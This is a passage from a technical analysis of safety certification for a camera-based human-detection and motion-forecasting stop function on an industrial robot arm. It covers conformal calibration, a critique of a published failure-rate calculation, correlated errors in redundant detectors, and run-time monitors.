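where φ is the list of features the network computes from the past poses and Λ summarises these features over the training data. The factor grows when the input is unlike the training data. On Human3.6M, the tenth of the inputs with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error, so κ identifies many of the difficult cases.

Hossain and colleagues calibrated 95% intervals on 512 excerpts and tested them on 1,024 others. Over nine combinations of dataset and protocol, the calibrated intervals had the best average rank for narrowness. But the 95% coverage applies to each coordinate separately, not to all the coordinates of a wrist or a whole body together. If each excerpt counts as one case, 512 excerpts can't support an error level below about 0.2%. The calibration and test excerpts were drawn at random from the same pool, which makes the two sets comparable but means both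 can contain the same people. The test therefore doesn't show whether the coverage would hold for a new worker.

Ma, Li and Liang (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction*, use a copula to calibrate the predicted distribution in a latent space rather than in physical space. Their network translates poses into this latent space, an internal set of numbers in which movements are easier to model. Thumm and colleagues cite a coverage of 0.793 for this method in physical space on Human3.6M, against a target of 0.95. The miss rate is thus 20.7%, about four times the intended 5%.

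A prediction region calibrated in a latent space keeps its coverage in physical space if the translation is exactly reversible and the software translates the entire region. But the translated region can have a complicated shape, and a stop check needs simple shapes such as spheres. A sphere drawn around a few translated samples is a new prediction set with no coverage guarantee of its own. Developers of a stop function should therefore compute the scores in metres, on the same shapes that the stop check uses.

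### New workers and new tasks

Exchangeability fails if the people or tasks change after calibration. A predictor calibrated on four experienced workers may have larger errors with a trainee who hesitates over the tray. Thumm and colleagues calibrated on recordings of a single person, so even ten thousand excerpts would have shown only how that person's movements vary.

The developers can treat each worker as one case. If 100 workers make the same number of movements and each worker's score is the largest prediction error across their movements, the largest of the 100 scores will cover all of a new worker's movements with a probability of at least 100/101, or about 99%. Reaching 99.99% would take 9,999 workers. The new worker must come from the same population and make no more movements than the others did.

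If only the mix of situations changes, weighting can help. Developers weight each calibration score by how much more common its situation is in the new setting, then take the threshold from the weighted scores. If kneeling rises from 2% of approaches to 10% at a new station, each kneeling case counts five times as much as before. A forecast for a kneeling worker then needs about 50,000 calibration cases, instead of 9,999, for an error level of 10⁻⁴.

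Weighting assumes that the developers know the new mix of situations, that the errors within each situation stay the same, and that the calibration data contain them all. It cannot account for a lunge, for example, if nobody lunged during calibration. Pasche and colleagues used weights to match the seasons of their river, but they left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. *Reaching the Tail* (2026), a paper on economic forecasts, likewise finds that coverage fails when the largest calibration errors are smaller than those that come later.

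Zhang and Carlone (2025) present *CUPS*, a method for estimating body shape and pose from video. They acknowledge that such data are not fully exchangeable and derive two bounds on the resulting loss of coverage. Such bounds are useful at an error level of 5%, but less so at very small error levels, where even a slight loss of coverage can exceed the error allowed. If a change of task pushes another 0.1% of the errors above the threshold, a miss rate of 0.01% becomes 0.11%.

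### Overlapping time windows

At 25 images a second, a recording of less than seven minutes yields 10,000 forecasts. That would be enough for an error level of 10⁻⁴, but the forecasts, like consecutive test images, are not independent. The Beta distribution assumes independence, so it would make the result look far more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore treat their calibration of time-dependent data as an empirical adjustment without a guarantee.

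Pasche and colleagues argue that weak, short-lived dependence should do little harm to average coverage. This is plausible for daily river levels over ten years, but less plausible for a few long recordings of the same worker.

The developers can avoid the problem by scoring each approach once, by its largest error. The guarantee then applies to a whole approach, which is also the unit used for the limits in the fault tree. The drawback is that the 9,999 cases must now be 9,999 approaches.

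### Adjusting the sets during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the error level while the system runs. After each forecast, the software calculates

α_new = α_old + γ(α − e)

where α is the target, γ is a step size, and e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level and makes the next sets larger, while every success makes them slightly smaller. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if the data are not exchangeable. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such sets to block unsafe actions of a robot among moving agents such as pedestrians.

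The drawback for a stop function is that the correction comes after the miss. The long-run average would also allow several misses in a row during an unusual task, as long as enough hours without misses followed. And the software needs the worker's actual position to register a miss, but the cell has only the detector's next estimate of it.

Small error levels make the adjustment impractical as well. With 9,999 calibration cases and a target of 10⁻⁴, one miss while the error level is at its target makes the prediction sets infinite. The level then needs 9,999 further forecasts to return to the target, whatever the step size, and the arm would stand still for almost seven minutes. An assessor may also object that changing the threshold in production is a form of learning after development, which TR 5469 does not allow for this usage level.

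### People who react to the robot

The worker's movements depend partly on the arm, and the arm's movements depend on the forecast. Developers might record their calibration data while the arm follows the fixed-speed rule and keeps well away. When the arm then uses the learned sets, it comes closer and moves faster. The worker may flinch or learn to reach in behind it, and neither movement is in the calibration data. Recalibrating on new data changes the thresholds, which changes the arm's behaviour again.

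Lindemann and colleagues assume in their proof that the vehicle's path does not change how pedestrians move. They consider this approximately true for a cautious car, and suggest robust conformal prediction where it isn't. That method enlarges the prediction sets so that the guarantee holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. Someone still has to justify the distance, and calibration data from the arm's old behaviour can't show how strongly people will react to its new behaviour.

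*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses the same problem for groups of agents that respond to one another. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) proposes changing the robot's behaviour in steps and adding a margin at each step for how people may react to the change. This works only if a small change in the robot's behaviour causes a limited change in people's behaviour.

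For the robot cell, the developers could start with the fixed-speed rule, let the arm come slightly closer to people, record new approaches and recalibrate before reducing the distance again. The final calibration set has to be recorded with people working beside the arm as it will run in production. At an error level of 10⁻⁴ and ten approaches an hour, each round of recalibration takes at least 1,000 hours of operation.

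## Estimating the failure rate of the whole chain: a published case

Calibrated prediction sets have a miss rate per forecast, but the standards limit dangerous failures per hour. In April 2026, Thumm and colleagues published a calculation that converts the miss rate into an hourly failure rate for a complete camera-based chain. They report a PFH of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 5% below the PL d ceiling, with a stated confidence of 99.999%.

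The calculation starts from 436 wrong forecasts of one person's movements. A simulation then places these movements around a robot 265 billion times and counts how often the arm would have touched the person.

### From two images to a position with an uncertainty

The person detector is a version of the YOLO26 network that outputs an image position and a covariance for each joint. If the worker's sleeve hides the wrist, the wrist's covariance should grow.

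Triangulation then finds the point in space that best fits both images. To carry the uncertainty along, the software calculates how far this point would shift if either image position shifted slightly. With these sensitivities collected in a matrix J, the covariance in space is

C₃D = J C₂D Jᵀ

C₂D contains the uncertainties in both images and the correlation between the two cameras' errors, which the researchers estimate from calibration data. The correlation matters because a loose sleeve can cause errors in the same direction in both cameras. The researchers also add a small constant uncertainty for systematic errors, such as a slightly misaligned camera.

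The formula is accurate only for small errors. If the detector confuses the left wrist with the right, the true position can be half a metre from the estimate, and the calculated covariance does not reflect this error.

### From past poses to spheres

The motion predictor receives the last 50 poses and their covariances. It converts each joint's path into frequencies, processes the low and high frequencies separately, and converts the result back into positions. Low frequencies describe the smooth course of a movement, and high frequencies describe its quick changes.

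The developers first train the network to predict only positions, then train the part that outputs covariances while keeping the rest fixed, and finally train the whole network together with a likelihood loss.

Adding the uncertainty estimate somewhat reduces accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, the mean joint error 0.4 seconds ahead was 54.5 millimetres after the first stage. It rose to 67.2 millimetres once the network had learned to work with camera-based poses and to output covariances. Repeating the last pose gave an error of 88.2 millimetres.

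Conformal prediction then sets the size of the spheres. The method divides each calibration error by √λ, where λ is the variance in the direction of greatest uncertainty. Each of the 13 joints has its own threshold α at each of the ten time steps, and the sphere's radius is α√λ. Because λ is the largest variance, the sphere is larger than necessary in other directions.

The forecasts are 40 milliseconds apart, but the arm moves continuously. Between forecasts, the software expands each sphere at the fixed top speed of 2.0 metres per second, or 8 centimetres over the 40 milliseconds. It does the same after the last forecast. The arm in the separation-distance example needs 0.55 seconds to react and stop, so during the last 0.15 seconds its check would use spheres enlarged by another 30 centimetres.

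### The out-of-distribution monitor

A monitor looks for inputs unlike those in the calibration data, using a score from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024). Training data determine some combinations of a network's parameters precisely and leave others almost free. The score is high when the output for a new image depends strongly on the almost free combinations, because the training data then provide little information about that image. The full calculation would involve a matrix with a row for every parameter, so the method stores only a compressed summary of the matrix's most important directions.

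Thumm and colleagues use one monitor for images and another for sequences of poses. They set each threshold so that 95% of ordinary calibration inputs pass. When the image monitor rejects an image, the software replaces the measured pose with the previously forecast one. It accepts a new motion forecast only if the last three poses all came from accepted images. Otherwise it keeps using the old forecast, which gets one step shorter each time and runs out after ten.

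Without this replacement, a single rejected image would make forecasts unusable for the next 50 images. The researchers calculated that this would invalidate 92.3% of forecasts if rejections were independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923). The measured share of invalid pose histories in the earlier version was only 14.75%, because rejected images tend to follow one another. The replacement rule lowered this share to 9.45% but raised the mean error by 2.6%.

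These tests measured how often the monitor interrupts operation but not how many dangerous inputs it catches. The monitor's design also leaves gaps. It scores the image from only one of the two cameras, so glare in the other could go unnoticed. To save computing time, it uses reduced networks that predict only the head and hand, and the motion monitor checks only one time step, in the middle of the forecast.

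The software also treats an image without a person as out-of-distribution, and the researchers defer the case of people entering and leaving the workspace to future work. This is a serious restriction for the example cell, where the worker is out of reach for 55 minutes an hour. The software would have to distinguish an empty cell from one in which it has missed the worker, and missing the worker is the error with the largest share in the fault tree.

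### The check against the stopping path

The spheres go to a stop check called SARA shield, which Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. The check examines the planned step and stop in short time intervals and rejects the whole motion if any robot link could overlap any body part in any interval.

The argument for its safety is an induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and every approved step comes with an approved stop.

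The proof assumes that the error and delay in measuring the person are bounded, that no body part exceeds a given speed, and that the arm follows its planned path within a known tolerance. In experiments with the shield, a motion-tracking system met the first condition. A learned chain can't guarantee such a bound, only that the true position will probably be inside the sphere. If the check rejects a new motion, the arm follows a stop that the check approved using an older forecast, so that forecast has to remain correct until the arm is at rest.

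### The recordings

All the human movement data comes from *Human3.6M* (Ionescu, Papava and colleagues, 2014), which shows 11 professional actors in 15 scenarios, such as talking on the phone, eating, greeting someone or walking a dog. The actors wore their own clothes and moved in an area of about 4 by 3 metres, with no robot present.

Thumm and colleagues train on five of the actors, calibrate on a sixth and test on a seventh.

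The seventh actor's joints left their spheres in 160 cases per million, 1.6 times the nominal rate of 10⁻⁴. The earlier version aimed for 99% coverage and reached 98.25%, which it attributed to faster movements in the test data than in the calibration data. A change of actor within the same laboratory was therefore enough to miss the target both times.

### Two upper limits and their product

The calculation is a version of the general conversion formula:

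PFH = N × P(F) × P(C | F)

N is the number of stop checks per hour (900,000), F is a failed prediction (at least one joint is outside its sphere), and C is a contact that occurs despite an approved check.

To estimate P(F), the researchers count 436 failed predictions in the test recordings. To estimate P(C | F), they place the person from each failed prediction at many positions around a simulated robot and count contacts. They use 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, about 600 million per failed prediction. The published PFH corresponds to four contacts.

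The calculation uses an upper confidence limit for each probability instead of the observed share. This Clopper–Pearson limit comes from the exact binomial method also used for the upper limit for missed persons, but the allowed probability that a limit is too low is 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5%. The probability that at least one limit is too low is then at most 10⁻⁵, which gives the 99.999% confidence level.

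For four contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, the limit is 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Together with a P(F) of 1.3%, the result is

900,000 × 0.0130 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The published values of P(F) must also be upper limits. A variant with larger spheres has a published P(F) of 4.62 × 10⁻⁴, although its joints leave their spheres in only one case per million. Each forecast has 130 spheres, so the observed share of failed forecasts can't exceed 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, even if no two misses occur in the same forecast. The 1.3% given for whole movements with a missed joint is therefore also an upper limit. With 436 failures, that limit is about 23% above the observed share, so the observed share must be close to 1.1%.

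At 1.3%, about 11,700 checks an hour would rely on a forecast that is wrong for at least one joint. The PFH is low almost entirely because the second probability is small. During most wrong forecasts, the arm is elsewhere or already stopping for another body part, or the joint is only just outside its sphere.

### The results

Thumm and colleagues compare four ways of drawing the spheres. The third column gives what their formula yields with the published inputs.

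| Prediction sets | Published PFH | Recalculated PFH |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 130 separate thresholds | 9.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.49 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, one threshold for all spheres | 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fixed speed of 2.0 metres per second | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, Gaussian spread without correction | 1.61 × 10⁻² | 1.55 × 10⁻² |

Two rows don't reproduce. The difference is small for the uncorrected spread, but the published figure for the fixed speed is 36% too high. The published figures imply that the learned sets fail six times as often as the fixed-speed sets, but the recalculated ratio is eight, so the main result looks slightly better than it is. The published and recalculated fixed-speed figures are both well below the PL d ceiling.

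The last row is the strongest argument for calibration. It uses the same network and forecasts as the first row, with different radii. If the designer used the model's covariance without correction and drew spheres that should contain 99.99% of a Gaussian distribution, the arm would touch the person about once every 62 hours. Calibration reduces this rate by a factor of 17,000. Even if the first row were wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, the uncorrected covariance would still be unacceptable for a safety function.

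The single threshold deserves more attention than the headline result because, by these calculations, it could let a designer give the arm more room than the fixed speed allows and also lower the failure rate. Its spheres have a median volume of about 0.41 cubic metres, which is 4.6 times larger than the separately calibrated ones but 40% less than the 0.69 cubic metres of the fixed-speed sets. Its calculated PFH is at least six times lower than that of the fixed-speed sets. The main variant gives the arm even more room, with a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the fixed-speed sets, but it uses nearly the whole PL d allowance.

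But the evidence for the single threshold is weaker. Its PFH is the value the formula gives for zero contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements. The test recordings can contain at most about five failed predictions for this variant, so what the PFH implies about contacts comes almost entirely from repositioning a handful of short movements around a simulated robot.

### What the placements can't add

A placement is a geometric test of whether the arm would have hit the person's left hand from that position, given how the hand moved and how far it left its sphere. Repeating the test from 600 million positions gives a very precise result for that hand movement, but no data on any other.

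Suppose one failed prediction in a thousand is a sudden lunge towards the gripper, and such a lunge ends in contact once in a million placements. A sample of 436 failures would have a 65% chance of containing no lunge. Lunges alone would add 10⁻⁹ to the true P(C | F), which is twelve times the published limit, and the PFH would be around 10⁻⁵. More placements would not reveal this, because they would only bring the calculated limit closer to the contact rate of the 436 sampled movements.

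The effect is even clearer in the single-threshold variant, where ten times as many placements make the calculated PFH ten times lower, as long as no contact occurs. A weekend of extra computing could move the figure from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 4 band with no additional people recorded.

The 436 failures are not independent either. They make up an observed 1.1% of forecasts, which implies roughly 41,000 forecasts in total. Each forecast uses 2.4 seconds of recording, so 41,000 separate excerpts would need 27 hours, but Human3.6M contains only about five hours of movement across all 11 actors. The excerpts must therefore overlap heavily, and one badly forecast reach can produce a run of failures.

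If each run contained ten forecasts on average, the effective number of failures would be about 44. The upper limit for P(F) would rise from 1.3% to about 2.0%, and the PFH would rise to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Thumm and colleagues could avoid this objection by counting runs instead of forecasts, but the main variant would then probably no longer meet the PL d limit at their confidence level.

The calculation counts each of the 900,000 checks separately, so a contact that several successive checks fail to prevent can count more than once. This errs on the safe side because it can make the estimated failure rate too high.

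### One person and no fast movements

One actor supplies the calibration data and another the test data, so the results can't show how much people differ. If each person counts as one case, the next person's largest scaled error has only a 50% chance of being smaller than the calibration actor's.

The scenarios in Human3.6M also differ from work at a robot. Nobody reaches past a moving gripper to straighten a part or pulls back because the arm has started to move.

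Removing all movements faster than 2.0 metres per second makes the PFH conditional, so the figure applies only as long as nobody moves faster than that. In defence of this choice, the fixed-speed rule rests on the same assumption, and including faster movements would have tested both methods outside their stated scope.

The evidence for this assumption is weaker than its place in the standards suggests. OSHA, the American workplace regulator, uses a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second for machine guarding. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, by Garnett, Davis and colleagues, traces that figure to a 1935 study of five men. *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* describes an experiment in which 40% of machine operators could reach faster than that. In the earlier version of their paper, Thumm and colleagues found about 2% of joint positions outside the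 sets for 1.6 metres per second, even though the actor was only performing everyday activities.

Assuming a fixed speed of 2.0 metres per second leaves fewer such cases, but a fast movement is more dangerous with the learned sets than with the fixed-speed sphere. The fixed-speed sphere has a radius of 0.80 metres after 0.4 seconds, so a hand moving at 2.5 metres per second ends up at most 20 centimetres outside it. The same hand can be much further outside a learned sphere that has shrunk because the worker was standing still.

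An assessor would want to know the PFH with the removed movements included. Even a rough value would show whether the learned sets fail gradually or abruptly when someone exceeds the assumed speed.

### How narrow the margin is

The estimate corresponds to a person being in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. This exposure is specific to the simulated workplace and can differ widely between real workplaces. The table shows how the main result changes with exposure and some of the other inputs.

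| Change to the calculation | PFH |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A fifth contact in the simulation | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Twice the exposure, with eight contacts in the simulation | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failures in runs of ten | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Twice the exposure, with the published limit doubled | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 95% confidence instead of 99.999% | 0.40 × 10⁻⁶ |

Every change except the last pushes the result over the PL d ceiling. The two calculations for doubled exposure differ because an upper limit grows more slowly than the count it is based on. The figure of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ assumes that someone repeats the simulation and finds eight contacts. A designer who has only the published result should use 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. On that basis, the cell reaches the ceiling at 2.42 minutes of exposure an hour, seven seconds more than the researchers used.

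More exposure can also make the requirement stricter. According to TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026), a technical blog post, exposure is rated as frequent in the risk graph if it occurs more than once every 15 minutes or takes up more than a twentieth of the operating time, which is three minutes an hour. MTS, a maker of test equipment, applies the same limits. A workplace with 2.3 minutes of exposure could still qualify for the lower rating if people approached no more than once every 15 minutes, but one with 4.6 minutes could not. For a serious injury that people can hardly avoid, the required level would then rise from PL d to PL e, and the PFH would be about 19 times the new ceiling.

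The example cell has one critical minute per hour. If the contact rate scales with exposure, its PFH would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, which meets PL d but not the company's own target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. This scaling is rough, because the arm, its speed and the worker's task also affect how often a wrong forecast leads to contact.

### What the confidence level covers

The last row of the table is in the researchers' favour. They chose a far stricter confidence level than usual, and this alone more than doubles the result. Without any allowance for chance, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. A fifth contact would not indicate that the system is worse than PL d requires, since at 95% confidence the result would stay below half the ceiling.

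The 99.999% confidence level covers only the uncertainty from counting a limited number of events. It assumes that the forecasts were independent, that the placements matched the real workplace and that future workers will move like the test actor. It does not measure how likely these assumptions are to be true. If an assessor thought there was a 10% chance that ordinary workers are much harder to predict than this actor, that doubt would be 10,000 times larger than the 0.001% chance of error that the confidence level allows.

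Testing more people would give better evidence, even at a lower confidence level. For example, an assessor would learn more about the next worker from a result at 95% confidence based on 50 workers in a real cell than from one at 99.999% confidence based on a single actor.

### From this figure to PL d

Even at face value, the main result leaves hardly any room for failures in the rest of the safety function. It accounts for 949 of the 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours that PL d allows. The controller, its modules and the contactors add about 12, which leaves about 39 for the cameras and the vision computer. The fault tree for the example cell estimates 180 for that hardware, so the total would be about 1,140, above the limit. With the single threshold, the total would be about 210, which would meet even the company's stricter target.

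Both totals include wrong positions and wrong forecasts but omit missed persons and late outputs, because the person was always in view in the test recordings. The fault tree allows 350 failures per billion hours for the two covered causes combined. The main result is 2.7 times as high, even though it includes only contacts and the fault tree includes every failure to stop when required.

The researchers also tested the system on a real arm. The earlier version reports that the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but doesn't give the number of approaches. The test shows that the parts work together in real time. However, it used a depth camera instead of triangulation, with an extra rule that rejected joints whose depth was more than 0.8 metres from the median, so it can't confirm the PFH of the chain with two ordinary cameras.

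Thumm and colleagues don't claim that their system reaches PL d, and they acknowledge that its single channel can't meet Category 3 alone. The two cameras form one channel because triangulation needs both of them and both feed the same computer. If either camera freezes on an old image, the calculated positions are wrong, and there is no second channel to stop the arm.

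## Adding redundancy, monitors and a fallback

Even if the PFH calculated for the two-camera chain were correct and left enough margin for hardware failures, the cell would still have only one channel, so its safety would depend on detecting when that channel fails.

A watchdog timer stops the arm when the computer hangs and an expected signal fails to arrive, and memory tests find defective cells. But when the detector misses the kneeling worker, the processor has calculated correctly and every self-test passes. High diagnostic coverage of the hardware is therefore no evidence that the system would detect a wrong output.

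Some faults fall between broken hardware and wrong answers. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen images, delayed data and calibration faults among the problems that combining several sensors may not solve. With a calibration fault, each sensor still appears healthy. In the robot cell, a camera knocked one degree out of line still delivers sharp images, but everything three metres away appears five centimetres from its true place. This error uses up the separation formula's whole allowance for error in the worker's measured position. Regular checks against fixed markers on the floor would reveal the misalignment.

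### What a second detector is worth

Suppose two detectors each miss the worker in one approach in 10,000, and the arm stops if either of them finds the worker. The cell then fails only when both miss. If the misses are independent, this happens in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of approaches. If the detectors have a share β of their misses in common, the probability is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the miss probability of one detector. The formula has the same two parts as the one for redundant contactors, but here the common cause might be a gap in the training data instead of a voltage surge. The table assumes ten approaches an hour.

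| Misses in common | Both miss, per approach | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All (same as one detector) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

If the two detectors share a tenth of their misses, the pair fails a thousand times as often as it would if the misses were independent, and a hundred times as often as the PL d ceiling allows. To stay below that ceiling, the detectors can share no more than about one miss in 1,100.

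Redundant detectors would need far less testing if their errors could be assumed independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates the saving for self-driving cars. By its method, each detector in the robot cell would need only about 11,700 approaches without a miss, instead of 30 million for the complete system. But the testers would also need about 27 million approaches to show that the errors are almost uncorrelated, which would cancel nearly all of the saving.

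A third network helps less than one might expect. For rare errors, the correlation between two networks' errors nearly equals the share of errors they have in common. If every correlation were as low as 0.01, a second network would reduce the failure probability by a factor of 100, but a third would reduce it by only another factor of 10.

### How often networks fail on the same inputs

Gottschalk and colleagues measured these correlations in pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects in small images. They varied the network design, the starting weights and the training data. With the same training data, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for objects, whether or not the designs differed. Training the networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for objects,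 but also made the networks less accurate.

They also tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by penalising a network during training for repeating another's mistake. With five networks and a strong penalty, the average error correlation for letters fell from 0.70 to 0.43, but the accuracy of the weakest network fell from about 92% to 39%.

Giving each network a different view worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. A second detector with that correlation would still reduce the misses in the robot cell only by a factor of four.

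These networks made errors on 8% to 34% of images, far more than a safety function could tolerate, and nobody has shown that the correlations stay the same when errors are rare. Detectors for complete scenes gave similar results, though. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The table shows three of the 21 pairs of detectors. Its last column is calculated from the published shares of objects on which both detectors, or at least one, made an error.

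| Pair of detectors | Average error rate of one | Both wrong | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 77% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 16.9% | 8.7% | 51% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 36% |

The two YOLO versions come from the same family and fail together most often. If FCOS and SSD failed independently, they would share about 20% of their errors. Even though they are the best pair, they share nearly twice that. The errors include false detections as well as missed objects, so these percentages can't directly replace β in the formula.

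In this study, using different models helped more than using different views. Five models were all wrong on 4.4% of objects, but one model fed by five cameras was wrong in all five views on 9.7%. The cameras stood side by side within 1.2 metres, so their views were nearly the same, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues rotated their digits through large angles. For the robot cell, this is a reason to put cameras on opposite walls, where a box that hides the worker from one camera may not hide them from the other. This placement helps only if a detection from one camera is enough to stop the arm, without triangulation.

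Splitting the training data between networks can also make each one less accurate. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), two networks trained on 30,000 images each were correct in 99.42% and 99.56% of cases, and their combination was correct in 99.57%. A single network trained on all 60,000 images was correct in 99.58%.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 24 programs written to one specification failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, and other researchers identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an important source of joint failures. If two teams train detectors from a data specification that omits kneeling people, both detectors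 will probably miss a kneeling worker, however different their designs are.

A second sensor removes more of the common causes of failure if it works on a different physical principle from the first. Sunlight can blind a camera but doesn't affect a radar's distance measurement. A laser scanner near the floor responds to anything solid, so its ability to detect a kneeling worker doesn't depend on whether the training images included one. However, if software on one computer merges the signals, a fault in that software can still disable both channels.

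### Treating a monitor as a diagnostic

A run-time monitor checks the learned chain during operation and stops the arm if something looks wrong. It does for wrong answers what a self-test does for hardware. Three quantities describe it:

- **The detection rate** is the share of dangerous errors that trigger an alarm.
- **The false alarm rate** is the share of correct outputs that trigger one.
- **The reaction time** runs from the start of the error to the alarm.

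If the learned chain makes λ dangerous errors an hour and the monitor catches a share D of them in time, the remaining rate is

PFH = λ(1 − D)

At ten approaches an hour, a detector that misses one approach in 10,000 makes 10⁻³ dangerous errors an hour. A monitor that catches 99% of these errors (D = 99%), the lower limit for "high" diagnostic coverage, reduces the rate to 10⁻⁵ an hour. Getting below the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶ an hour requires D above 99.9%.

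D counts only the errors that the monitor detects in time. If a monitor eventually detects 99% of errors but only 90% before the arm can reach the worker, D is 90%. The designer can allow more time by increasing the separation distance by 26 centimetres for each extra tenth of a second.

False alarms don't affect this PFH, but they limit how sensitive the monitor can be. The cameras deliver 90,000 pairs of images an hour. A monitor that rejects 5% of ordinary images, as the one in the published two-camera chain does, would raise 4,500 false alarms an hour. Limiting false stops to one an hour would require a false alarm rate of about one in 90,000.

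Demonstrating the detection rate is hard because testers need dangerous errors for the monitor to catch. To show D ≥ 99% with 95% confidence, they need 299 independent dangerous errors, and the monitor has to catch them all. The detector in the example would take about three million approaches to produce that many. Showing 99.9% would take 30 million, as many as testing the system without any credit for the monitor. Testers can provoke errors with glare or grey overalls, but the result then applies only to the kinds of error they thought of provoking.

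### What different monitors can detect

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they look for:

- **Operating-domain monitors** check stated conditions, often with extra sensors. In the cell, a light meter could stop the arm below 300 lux.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** look for inputs unlike the training data, for example images with unusual brightness or few edges.
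- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for signs that the model itself is failing, in its internal signals or its output.

Dario and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection at best a rough proxy for model errors, since a model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. Such a monitor may not flag a sharp, well-lit image of a kneeling worker, even if the perception model misses the worker.

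A simple check of the output would work better here. People can't vanish from the middle of a cell, so the software can stop the arm whenever a tracked person disappears anywhere except at an exit. This would catch the three-second miss of the kneeling worker, and engineers can verify the rule by conventional methods. The check can't help if the detector never found the worker.

Multiplying the gains from redundancy and monitoring assumes that the monitor catches shared misses as readily as others. On that assumption, two detectors with a tenth of their misses in common, which fail 10⁻⁴ times an hour, would come down to the PL d ceiling with a monitor of D = 99%. Gottschalk and colleagues found that monitors relying on a network's confidence tend to catch shared misses less readily. Among the letters on which the two networks were most confident, their errors had a correlation of 1.0, compared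 with 0.25 to 0.45 among the least confident. Some of those confident errors may be mislabelled letters, but a monitor that looks for low confidence would overlook any that are real.

### Why a high ranking score is not diagnostic coverage

Researchers usually report a monitor's ranking score (AUROC), which covers every possible threshold, but an installed monitor uses only one. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) points out that the thresholds that produce few false alarms usually matter most, because anomalies are rare.

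Suppose a monitor can clearly separate 95% of a detector's errors from its correct outputs, but the other 5% look exactly like correct outputs. The monitor scores an error in that 5% as more suspicious than a correct output only half the time, so its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, which most papers would present as an excellent result. At a tolerable false alarm rate, it catches about 95% of errors. To catch 99%, it would have to flag four fifths of the errors that look correct, which would mean also rejecting four fifths of the correct outputs.

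*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for learned controllers, reports that a monitor may separate normal from abnormal cases well but still be slow to cross its alarm threshold.

The score may not carry over to another camera either. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built simple monitors that learn the normal appearance of a surveillance scene and flag anything unusual. Their average AUROC fell from 0.704 on the same scene to 0.499, no better than chance, on a different one. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the monitors typically raised about 26,000 false alarms an hour on their own scene, out of 36,000 frames. The network with the best score on a single scene, 0.901, had the worst average on new scenes.

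Rashidi's monitors are deliberately basic, and they flag cyclists on footpaths and people running, not a detector's errors. The false alarm figures therefore don't predict how a purpose-built monitor would perform in the cell. The drop in performance on new scenes is more relevant, because a supplier who calibrates a monitor in a laboratory would have to show that it also works in front of the customer's wall and fixtures.

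### SafeML with a Bayesian network

SafeML is a monitoring method that compares the data arriving in operation with the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected it to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Their simulated example is a line of automated vehicles following a leader. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and the system works as follows:

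1. The neural network assigns the sign to one of 43 classes.
2. SafeML compares the image's red, green and blue values with those of training images from the predicted class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match the other.
3. Repeated random sampling gives the probability of a distance at least this large if the image belonged to the class. SafeML flags the image if this probability is 1% or less.
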